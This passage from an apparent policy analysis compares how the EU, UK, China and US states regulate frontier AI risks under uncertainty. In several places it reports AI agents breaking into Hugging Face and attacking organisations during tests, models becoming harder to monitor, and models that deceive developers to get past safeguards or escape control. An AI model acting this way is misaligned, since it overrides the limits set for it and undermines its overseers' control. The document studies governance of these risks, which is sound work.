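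California's experience so far is similar. The state adopted SB 53 in September 2025, and no leading developer is known to have left because of it. The law mainly requires disclosure, so a company would lose far more by moving its researchers or giving up its customers than by complying. A company might leave to avoid a year-long licensing procedure, however, so California's experience is weak evidence of how developers would respond to a strict rule.

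Moving to another country may not free a company from the rule, because some laws apply to everyone who sells in a market, wherever they are based. The EU's AI Act covers providers outside the Union if they intend people in the Union to use their systems' output. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) quotes the Act's explanation that this is meant to "prevent the circumvention of this Regulation". A developer that moved from Paris to Dubai would still have to comply unless it gave up its European customers, which is expensive when the market is large.

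Some companies may find it easier to avoid strict rules through narrow legal definitions than by relocating. *Red Teaming AI Policy* gives the example of Workday, which makes recruitment software and has proposed that AI laws apply only where the AI is the "controlling" factor in an important decision. The company could then argue that a system that only gathers information for a human recruiter is exempt. Estimates of relocation would miss this kind of avoidance.

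Training a frontier model takes advanced chips, enormous data centres, a lot of electricity and skilled staff, and few countries have all of these. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that most countries in the Global South cannot train large models, whatever their laws or national strategies. A developer that wants to avoid strict rules therefore has few places to move.

A company can use computers abroad without moving its offices. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) warns that developers might send their computing work to countries with weaker rules, and that cloud companies might relocate too. It recommends international standards to prevent this, and proposes that cloud companies keep records and help verify what their customers are doing. A government can also write its rule to cover models that domestic companies train anywhere in the world.

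These obstacles do not apply to small projects. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anybody in any country can alter the model on far less powerful computers than those used to train it. Restrictions on training the largest models should therefore displace a much smaller share of the work than restrictions on altering published models would.

Customers and staff can also move to a less careful firm in the same country. An opinion article in Financial Express points out that OpenAI could lose its lead if it spent another six months testing its next model while Anthropic or Google continued at full speed. A rule that covers every frontier developer removes this disadvantage, unlike an order that binds only one company, such as the six-month delay in the pathogen example. If the regulator has good evidence that one model has a dangerous ability, it should test rivals' models for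 the same ability, or it may only shift the danger to a competitor.

### Undisclosed internal use

Keeping a model in-house is the easiest way to avoid rules on release, because nobody has to relocate. The company can still use it to write software, analyse data or design the next model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a working system available only within the organisation that developed it.

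Internal systems can be more dangerous than the versions customers use. Developers often give their own researchers "helpful-only" models, designed to comply with any request. They may also let a system read confidential code, change experimental software, start training runs or direct other AI systems. An employee could misuse such a system deliberately or give it a careless instruction. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in an OpenAI test, so delaying a model's release would not have stopped them.

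Outsiders also learn much less about internal systems. When a company releases a model, customers complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it. When a company uses a model only internally, outsiders get none of this information unless the company shares it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that developers will keep more systems entirely to themselves as the economic and strategic incentives to do so grow, but acknowledges that little is known about how companies use such systems now.

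Kwon and Casper examined how three laws and one bill covered internal use in January 2026.

| Law or bill | Does it cover internal use? | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Apparently, when a company puts a system into service for its own use, except for systems built solely for scientific research | The developer decides which changes are large enough to require a new assessment |
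| California's SB 53 | Yes | Terms such as "extensively" are undefined, and nobody independently checks the developer's summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | The same weaknesses; developers must register, but not their internal systems |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (federal bill) | Not in practice, because enforcement begins with external release | Officials can demand code and data, but must already know which company to investigate |

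Periodic reporting is a particular problem for internal systems because they change continuously. Products usually have numbered versions that a regulator can assess before release, but a company can alter an internal system every day, connect it to new data and let it control more software. The Californian and New York laws require quarterly summaries of internal use but don't specify which changes developers must disclose between them.

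It is hard to tell how much of this activity is displacement. Developers would use their best models internally even without regulation, because faster research gives them an advantage over competitors. Only the additional internal use that a restriction causes should count towards *s*. For example, if a six-month delay leads a company to use a model in-house for six extra months, those months are displacement. The delay does not address the danger from internal use that would have happened anyway.

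Keeping the pathogen model in-house would protect the public from most misuse, because a company can vet a few thousand employees more easily than millions of customers. But if a model might escape its developer's control, delaying its release might achieve nothing, or even increase the danger if researchers used the extra time to give the model more freedom. A regulator worried about loss of control therefore needs rules that apply before release.

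Other industries already have such rules. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site and drug companies must submit trial plans before testing and results along the way. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies to examine training as well as finished models. Such inspectors would make internal use less secret without forbidding it, which would lower *k* even if *s* stayed the same.

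### The argument about China

Even if no American company moves, opponents of regulation argue that restrictions would slow American companies while Chinese companies continued at full speed and took the lead. An authoritarian government might then gain a military and intelligence advantage, and companies outside American control would decide how carefully to develop the most dangerous systems. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", and that some authoritarian regimes were already using AI for military purposes, surveillance and propaganda. OpenAI told the American government the following month that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

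Companies gain from this argument, but it could still be right. If a less careful developer would reach the same dangerous ability a month later, an American delay would protect people for only a month. The United States might also have less influence over international standards if it lost its lead.

Abiri calls the policy of giving up safety rules to win this race the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it depends on three false assumptions: that a technological lead lasts, that regulation seriously slows companies, and that moving faster makes a country safer.

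To show that leads don't last, he cites Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, in which the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The figures do show that a rival can catch up quickly, but they are more than a year old, and a gap in test scores doesn't translate directly into months of lead. Scores also bunch together when a test becomes too easy for all the leading models.

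Both sides can cite a narrow gap between countries as support. Abiri takes it to mean that a country would be giving up lasting safeguards for a temporary advantage. His opponents could reply that a country with a narrow lead can't risk even a short delay. They disagree about how much a lead of a few months matters. For most commercial uses it matters little to a country, since the loser gets a similar product soon afterwards. It could be decisive if AI begins to improve itself so quickly that the leader pulls permanently ahead, but such runaway progress is still speculative.

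Abiri's claim that regulation doesn't slow companies is less persuasive. He says investment flows towards regulated markets and cites environmental rules that encouraged companies to invent cleaner products. But the relative fall in European technology investment after the GDPR is evidence against this as a general rule. Dechezleprêtre and Sato, whose review he cites, also concluded that the benefits of such inventions did not appear to outweigh regulated companies' costs. A safer claim is that light rules slow frontier developers very little. A reporting duty would hardly affect a race with China, though a long halt in training could easily decide it.

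Abiri's argument about security can hold even if regulation has drawbacks. Software spreads quickly, so a dangerous ability that one country develops in a hurry may soon be available to its enemies. He expects a race without safeguards to first worsen cyberattacks and disinformation, then help more people build biological weapons, and eventually produce systems that nobody can control. An American company that lost control of such a system would endanger Americans at least as much as a Chinese company would.

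Rules that delay the release of new American models may also slow Chinese developers, if they learn partly by copying those models. Anthropic has said that Chinese companies tried to extract capabilities from its models, according to Financial Express. But Chinese developers can do much of their research without copying, and nobody has measured how much they depend on it.

Suppose, for illustration, that American developers have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and that a rule would halve it. The rule reduces the total risk as long as the chance of a catastrophe caused by Chinese developers rises by less than one percentage point in response. That chance might not rise at all, since Chinese developers may be hurrying because American ones are, and could take more care if the Americans slowed down. But they might instead see an opportunity to take the lead and hurry more. The case against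 regulation relies on Chinese developers hurrying more, while the case for acting alone often relies on them taking more care.

If countries coordinate, the case for a rule depends less on guesses about how dangerous displaced work would become. If the countries that would receive a third of the displaced work stay outside an agreement and the rest adopt the same rule, *s* might fall from 30% to 10%. The displaced work would then have to become ten times as dangerous, rather than 3.3 times, before a fully effective rule backfired. Rivals would also lose much less by slowing down together than alone. *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, a Financial Times column carried by The Irish Times, mentions a proposal by two former American treasury secretaries, Hank Paulson and Robert Rubin, for an AI cooperation treaty between the United States and China. The columnist supports coordination but guesses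 that governments will do little for now, because national security gives them an excuse not to act. The American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI.

An agreement would still need verification, which McGinnis thinks is impossible. This view is too pessimistic about the largest training runs, because data centres that use as much electricity as a city are hard to hide. It is more realistic about what companies do with a model after training, because checking that would require inspectors inside American and Chinese companies, and each government would have to trust them not to steal its most valuable technology.

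## How have the European Union, the United Kingdom and China weighed unproven risks?

Of the three, only the European Union legally requires AI developers to guard against catastrophes that have not happened. The United Kingdom pays scientists to look for such dangers but has no statute on frontier models, and China's binding rules mostly concern services offered to the public.

### How the AI Act came to cover general-purpose models

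In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that would regulate AI according to how it is used. It would ban a few uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and impose heavy duties on high-risk ones, such as sorting job applicants. Providers of chatbots and deepfakes would only have to disclose that these were artificial, and most other software would face no new duties. Kaivanto reports that the innovation principle guided the Act throughout its development, and regulating by use does avoid burdening products that nobody considers dangerous.

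But a regulator can sort uses only if it knows what a system is for. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made that difficult, because the same model could write a poem, screen a job application or explain how a virus spreads. The European Parliament wanted duties on the models themselves. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued that the law should regulate applications and leave models to codes of conduct. Under that December's compromise, every provider of a general-purpose model has fairly light duties, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training content, and providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier ones.

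The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also affect the EU market significantly, either because so many people use the models or because they could harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society on a large scale. The harm can be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", a phrase that recurs in the European Commission's *Recital 110*, part of the Act's official explanation. A risk can therefore qualify before anyone has been hurt and without an estimate of its probability. The definition excludes pure conjecture but doesn't specify how much evidence makes a harm foreseeable, the same gap left by Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic.

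Officials can't observe such a risk directly, so they start from the computation used to train a model. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls computation "one of the relevant approximations" for capability, and says that people may understand a model's full abilities better after its release. The Commission can therefore also designate a model below the threshold.

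A provider must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so they may have to give notice before training ends. The provider may contest the classification, but it must then show from the model's capabilities that there is no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025). This puts part of the burden of proof on the provider, but it is still much milder than strong precaution, because a provider that accepts the classification can sell the model without a licence.

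Over time, the two tests for systemic risk can come to cover different models. Recital 111 defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model that could help somebody make a pathogen might fall outside this definition once better models overtook it, even though it would be just as dangerous as before. The fixed threshold covers a growing number of ordinary models as computation gets cheaper. The Commission can correct both problems by designating particular models and amending the threshold, but only if it notices them.

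### What the duties require

Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, test them adversarially (by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find and protect the models from theft. They must also report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025, turns these duties into procedures. It names four risks that every signatory must assess:

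- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation.

Signatories must also define in advance the levels of risk that trigger stronger safeguards, which makes the Code a set of if-then commitments. But each company proposes its own levels and decides what risk is acceptable, though the AI Office can challenge both. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply with the Act in some other way.

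The table compares the evidence for some of the dangers with the dates from which authorities can enforce the corresponding rules.

| Rule | Evidence of the danger | Enforceable from |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on recruitment and benefits software | Demonstrated: discrimination and wrongful refusals | December 2027 |
| Labels on deepfakes | Demonstrated: deception | August 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems for sexual deepfakes without consent | Demonstrated: abuse of real people | December 2026 |
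| Assessment of cyber offence | Demonstrated, though not on a catastrophic scale | August 2026 |
| Assessment of loss of control | Unauthorised actions demonstrated; permanent loss of control speculative | August 2026 |
| Assessment of biological weapons | Speculative; the one randomised trial found no significant help for novices | August 2026 |

The EU mostly applies bans to practices with identifiable victims, and asks for tests, records and reports where the danger is unproven. This fits Randall's formula, under which a more potent remedy needs stronger evidence. Most duties on frontier models are what Casper and colleagues call process regulation, and they should produce some of the missing evidence. But the duty to reduce systemic risk could restrict companies much more, because a developer that found a serious danger and had no adequate safeguard would have to hold the model back.

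### Did the EU delay rules for familiar harms?

The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties on high-risk uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those on AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission still gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as planned. One could conclude that Europe delayed protection against familiar harms while going ahead with rules for catastrophes that may never occur.

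The delay hurts people exposed to the familiar harms. Dutch tax officials used risk-scoring software in a campaign that wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, and the postponed duties address failures of this kind. The effect can also outlast the delay, because a company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. Companies therefore have 16 more months to launch recruitment software without meeting these duties. Frequent updates will change some of these products enough to bring them under the law.

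But the package's text attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, not to a ranking of catastrophes above discrimination. The European Commission had proposed the package, and Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it on 8 July. The text also makes a proportionality argument, concluding that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs by more than the date was worth. The rules for general-purpose models faced neither obstacle. Their Code of Practice had been ready for a year, and a single office in Brussels enforces them against relatively few companies. The law firm Steptoe notes that the package did not change those duties or the existing bans.

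The other changes also count against the conclusion. Rules on labelling deepfakes took effect on 2 August, although providers of systems already on the market got four more months to add machine-readable marks. Legislators also added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent. In January, the Commission had opened an investigation into manipulated sexual images made with Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The ban, which addresses a demonstrated harm, therefore starts less than a year after that investigation opened.

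The ban is also carefully drafted to be proportionate. The part on sexual deepfakes covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, and nothing in the ban stops developers from building models that can generate images. A provider that never intended its system for such material breaks the law only if the system foreseeably and repeatedly produces it and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Users break the law only if they make the material on purpose. Legislators could be this precise because they knew what the harm looked like, whereas nobody could yet draft an equally narrow rule against loss of control.

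The delay is still partly the EU's fault, since European authorities failed to prepare for a date they had chosen. The Commission's original proposal would have started the high-risk duties six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards were ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that Parliament and the Council rejected this and insisted on fixed dates. Fixed dates are better for the people the duties protect, because finishing the standards late does not postpone the duties. But companies may again have to comply without standards, at greater cost.

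### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office can now demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate their models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of the annualised revenue reported in August would be almost $2 billion, about 78 times the hypothetical compliance bill in the earlier example. On cost alone, compliance would be worth it for such a company if it lowered the chance of the maximum fine by more than about 1.3 percentage points.

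That calculation assumes that the office would discover a breach. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). They would struggle to repeat the tests of several frontier developers, so for now the office depends heavily on what companies tell it. The new law asks the Commission to provide enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but does not specify how many.

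In late August the office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set concerned the safety and security of models, including outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. According to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received requests. She said the risks were currently mainly in cybersecurity, but warned that people might one day use powerful models to develop biological weapons, or that terrorists might obtain such models.

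Virkkunen also said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. That standard could give companies another reason not to look for dangers or write them down. Regulators can reduce this incentive by making every developer run the same tests and by checking the results themselves.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many had occurred, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. Officials also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Several campaign groups and researchers urged European leaders in an open letter to verify what providers declare about their computing power and test results. In December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*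 reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

The case could decide how far the Act applies to AI companies' internal work. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Claude models that attacked three other organisations did so during tests, and the Act exempts some research before a product goes on sale. But KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) points out that providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce risks from development. The duties may not cover the stage at which these incidents happened if the exemption prevails, but if the Commission does, companies will have to treat dangerous experiments much as they treat dangerous products.

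Virkkunen claimed in August that Europe had "anticipated this development". The claim has some merit on loss of control, since legislators wrote the duty when the danger was almost entirely theoretical. But the duty did not prevent the attack by OpenAI's agents, even though it had applied for nearly a year by then. The Commission could not enforce it until the month after the attack, so the incident is weak evidence about whether enforcement would work.

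### Britain's choice to test before legislating

Britain has so far preferred to gather evidence on frontier models rather than legislate. In February 2024 the Conservative government accepted that every country would eventually need AI legislation, but wanted to understand the risks better first. It feared that early rules would miss the real dangers, become outdated or hold back innovation. That year the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. It won the election in July, but the government's September 2026 update on AI policy listed no bill on frontier models.

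In the meantime the government funds the AI Security Institute to investigate speculative risks, and the institute's tests supply much of the public evidence on cyberattacks and rule-breaking by AI agents. Existing regulators apply their own laws to AI in medicine, finance and other fields. Parliament does legislate when a harm is clear. In 2025, for example, it made it a crime to create sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent.

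This approach places very little burden on developers and leaves open what law to write. But information is more useful to someone who can act on it. In the earlier example of option value, six months of tests were worth waiting for only because the regulator could block the release of a harmful model. The institute can't block a release. If it found a grave danger a week before a launch, it could warn the developer and ministers, but the outcome would depend mainly on the developer. Ministers could ask Parliament for an emergency law, but the law might come too late if the company was about to publish the model's weights.

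On 14 September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A single regulator would close one gap, because no existing British regulator is responsible for general-purpose models as such. But the committee's case rests on severe risks to human rights, and a bill covering all of them would be a large undertaking. The EU took more than three years to turn its proposal into a law in force, and then postponed much of it. A government worried mainly about frontier models could probably act sooner with a short bill giving the institute a legal right to test them and ministers the power to delay a release.

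### China's rules for particular services

China regulates AI one kind of service at a time. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has joined other agencies in issuing rules on recommendation algorithms (in force since 2022), synthetic media (January 2023) and generative AI (August 2023). A company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the public a generative service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

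This procedure is closer to strong precaution than anything in the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, but its strictness does not mean that officials are worried about catastrophe. The generative AI rules address discrimination, privacy and false information, and they forbid content that threatens the state's authority. A service can therefore fail because of what it writes about politics, even if nobody thinks it could cause an epidemic or escape human control.

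Chinese regulators also made concessions to developers. An April 2023 draft would have required companies to guarantee that their training data were truthful and accurate, which hardly anyone could do with data from the internet. The final version requires only that they take effective measures to improve the data. It also exempts research and systems that companies do not offer to the public in China. These rules would therefore not cover a frontier model that a Chinese company used only in its own laboratory, although other laws, such as those against hacking, still would.

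China's rules on human-like AI, which cover services that imitate a person's character and form emotional relationships with users, have applied since 15 July 2026. The draft of December 2025 required providers to remind people after two hours of continuous use that they were talking to a machine, and to have a human take over when a user threatened suicide. It also required a security assessment once a service reached a million registered users or 100,000 active users a month. The dangers are dependence and self-harm, which have affected individual users, but nobody knows how common they are.

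The number of users is a sensible trigger for such harms, because a companion app with a million customers can make more people dependent than one with a thousand. It would be a poor trigger for biological weapons, where a single user might be enough to cause the harm. The EU's compute threshold can identify a powerful model before anybody has used it, but it would miss a companion app that upset millions of teenagers if the app's model was trained with little compute.

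Chinese officials address catastrophic AI risks mainly in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024. The framework covers the risk that future systems might acquire resources by themselves, copy themselves and try to take control from humans. A September 2025 revision made preventing loss of control a guiding principle. Chinese officials therefore take seriously much the same danger that the EU's Code of Practice addresses, but the framework is guidance and creates no legal penalties.

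Even without a binding rule, Chinese developers may not be free to ignore the danger, because the government can put pressure on companies in ways that outsiders do not see. Chinese companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe must also obey the AI Act, so some of them may have a legal duty to assess loss of control under EU law before they have one under Chinese law.

### Triggers, proof and review

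| | What triggers a duty | Who must show what | When officials review the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk uses | The purpose of the system | The provider shows that it meets the requirements before sale | Every year for the list of uses; more widely by August 2028 |
| EU, frontier models | 10^25 FLOP of training, or designation by the Commission | The provider assesses and reduces the risks; the Commission must establish a breach before it can impose a fine | The threshold whenever necessary; the Act more widely by August 2028 |
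| UK, frontier models | No statutory trigger; developers agree to tests | The government's scientists look for dangers | No fixed date, as there is no statute |
| China, public services | The kind of service and, in some cases, its influence or number of users | The provider completes the required assessment and registration | No fixed timetable; regulators add rules for new services |

Suppose the company in the pathogen example had trained its model with more than 10^25 FLOP and planned to release it in all three places. In the EU it would have to assess the biological risk and write down why it considered the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office could demand those documents and test the model itself. In Britain the company could invite the institute to test the model, but would not have to. In China it would need to complete a security assessment before launching a public chatbot,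 but the generative AI rules would not specifically require it to find out whether a novice could use the model to make a pathogen.

Neither the European Union, the United Kingdom nor China would automatically impose the six-month delay that the biologists want. The EU comes closest, because a developer that could not justify the remaining risk would have to add safeguards or wait. But EU officials would first see the developer's own assessment, and they would have to find a flaw in it quickly with only a small staff. The UK has the scientists to do this but no legal power to make the developer wait.

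The EU has the clearest timetable for correcting mistakes in its rules, as the Commission's 2000 guidance on precaution recommends. *Article 112* of the AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the list of high-risk uses and the bans. A wider evaluation is due by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that. Frontier models can change a lot in four years, so it matters whether the Commission amends the compute threshold between evaluations. It must do so when necessary, but the text in force in July 2026 still had the original figure of 10^25 floating-point operations.

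## How have American states and the federal government weighed unproven risks?

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing frontier models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but the governor vetoed it. California and New York have since adopted laws that mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and legislators are now turning to independent audits. The federal government has no comparable law on frontier models and has repeatedly tried to stop states from passing their own.

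### SB 1047 and the duty to prevent

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", which it defined as:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
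- the same amount of harm from a model that acts with little human supervision and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other harms of comparable severity.

Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer was responsible only for the danger its model added.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol and publish it with trade secrets removed. Before using or releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it internally for anything except training and evaluation. Outside auditors would have checked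 compliance every year from 2026. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who could train such models.

In the pathogen example, the company would have had to decide whether the risk was unreasonable. It would not have needed the state's permission to release the model, but California's attorney general could have asked a court to block the release. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeated violation. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum fine would have been $100 million or $300 million.

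The bill was stricter than weak precaution but did not require developers to prove safety first. An early version came closer to requiring that, since it called for a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk. The final text required only reasonable care, a familiar standard from negligence law, but legislators also moved the first audits up from 2028 to 2026.

### What legislators knew in 2024

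The evidence for California's SB 1047 was almost entirely speculative. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 1047* (2024), cites open letters from AI researchers, executives and former OpenAI employees, as well as federal guidance on managing AI risks. It also quotes a think tank's warning that rules would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harm. The committee acknowledged that the bill addressed models "not yet known to exist", since it covered only those trained with roughly ten times as much computation as any model at the time. The committee doubted that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, and accepted that models above the threshold might be completely harmless.

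The committee's main defence was that little would be lost if the duties proved unnecessary. It called them "not onerous" because they applied only to very expensive models and resembled what developers already said they were doing. That claim is plausible for protocols and risk assessments. If compliance had cost the hypothetical $25 million a year, a developer with a harmless model would have lost money but could still have released the model.

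The cost could have been much higher for a developer that publishes its model's weights, because the bill also made it responsible for many altered copies, a problem the committee noticed. OpenAI had said that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning (further training on new examples) with 50 to 100 samples, or about 200,000 tokens, the fragments of text that models process. According to a leaked and possibly unreliable document, GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. Yet responsibility would pass to whoever altered the model only if the fine-tuning used nearly a third of the original threshold for computation. A careful developer might have kept its weights private because it could not predict what strangers would do with them. That would have prevented some misuse if the model was dangerous, but if it wasn't, researchers and small companies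 would have lost a great deal.

Industry groups opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that it would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California", according to the law firm Linklaters. Tokson, who favours maximin for AI, called the bill a small step in the right direction.

### The governor's veto

In his veto message, California's governor, Newsom (2024), agreed with the bill's author that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He gave three main reasons for rejecting the bill.

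One of his objections was that the bill covered only the largest models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. This objection had some merit. The bill let officials change the computation threshold from 2027, but only legislators could lower the $100 million cost threshold, so a cheap model for designing pathogens would have been exempt until they passed another law. That is a reason to cover more models, but it doesn't show that the largest ones should have gone unregulated in the meantime.

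Newsom also objected that the bill ignored where people use a model and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This criticism is reasonable for a risk such as discrimination, which depends on whether an employer uses the model to choose staff or to write a newsletter. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because the same chatbot that helps some people with recipes could give someone else dangerous instructions.

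Finally, he wanted rules that rested on "empirical evidence and science", including an analysis of how AI's abilities were developing. By then he had signed more than a dozen bills on what he called specific, known risks. Demanding evidence would have been reasonable before imposing a ban or a long delay, but less so before imposing the bill's testing and reporting duties, which would have produced some of that evidence.

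State senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that the veto left companies facing "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reported.

### What counts as evidence?

Newsom asked a group of researchers to propose better rules. Fortune (2024) reported that the group would be led by Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047 and whose AI company had raised $230 million. Its job included the "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" that Newsom wanted, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

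The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, argued that evidence includes simulations, adversarial tests and lessons from other industries as well as observed harms. It noted that people can predict that a nuclear weapon could destroy a city without seeing one do so. The report also described how tobacco and oil companies had withheld from the public what they knew about their products. It recommended transparency, independent assessment, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but did not endorse a particular bill.

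The nuclear comparison supports acting before a disaster, but it makes the science of AI look stronger than it is, because AI has no theory as well tested as the physics of a bomb. The comparison with tobacco is more useful for choosing a rule. If companies know more about the risks than the public does, requiring disclosure would reveal any dangers they have found while placing little burden on companies that have found none.

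### SB 53 and the duty to disclose

On 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required and published | Required and published |
| Release despite an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Allowed |
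| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Checks on customers who rent computing power | Required | None |
| Internal use | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Developers send the state summaries of their risk assessments |
| Largest fine | 30% of the cost of training computation | $1 million per violation |

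SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, from a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or from a model evading the control of its developer or user. As in the EU, the word "foreseeable" means that the definition covers dangers that have never occurred.

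The law requires a large developer to follow the plan it publishes, but does not set a level of safety. If the pathogen company's plan said it would delay any model that gave novices substantial help, California could fine it for releasing one. However, the company could rewrite the plan and publish its reasons. The law makes companies' if-then commitments partly enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

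The fine is a weak deterrent for the largest companies. At the revenue reported in August, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Bad publicity, or a lawsuit that uses the company's own documents as evidence, would probably deter it more.

SB 53's narrower duty to report incidents may matter more than its smaller fine. SB 1047 would have covered any incident in which a model acted without a user's request and demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 covers a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around safeguards, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits SB 1047's wording much better than SB 53's. Nobody was physically hurt, so OpenAI seems to have had a legal duty to report the attack to California only if the agents had deceived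 the company in the way SB 53 describes.

If the dangers are unreal, SB 53 will have burdened developers with some paperwork and perhaps a few embarrassing disclosures. The law does not directly prevent harm, but it may give officials, rivals and the public an earlier warning if the dangers are real. Suppose ten developers each spent $25 million a year to comply. The law would then be worth its cost if it lowered the annual chance of a $100 billion epidemic by a quarter of a percentage point, which would be a large reduction for disclosure alone to achieve. But $25 million is a high estimate, since most of these companies already published safety plans. At $2.5 million each, the law would have to lower the chance by only 0.025 percentage points.

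New York followed a similar path more quickly. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that forbade developers to release a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the rest close to SB 53. Starting in January 2027, developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that already complies with SB 53 will mostly have to report faster and register with the state, so the law adds little cost. It also adds little protection, though officials will hear about some incidents 12 days sooner.

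### The turn to audits

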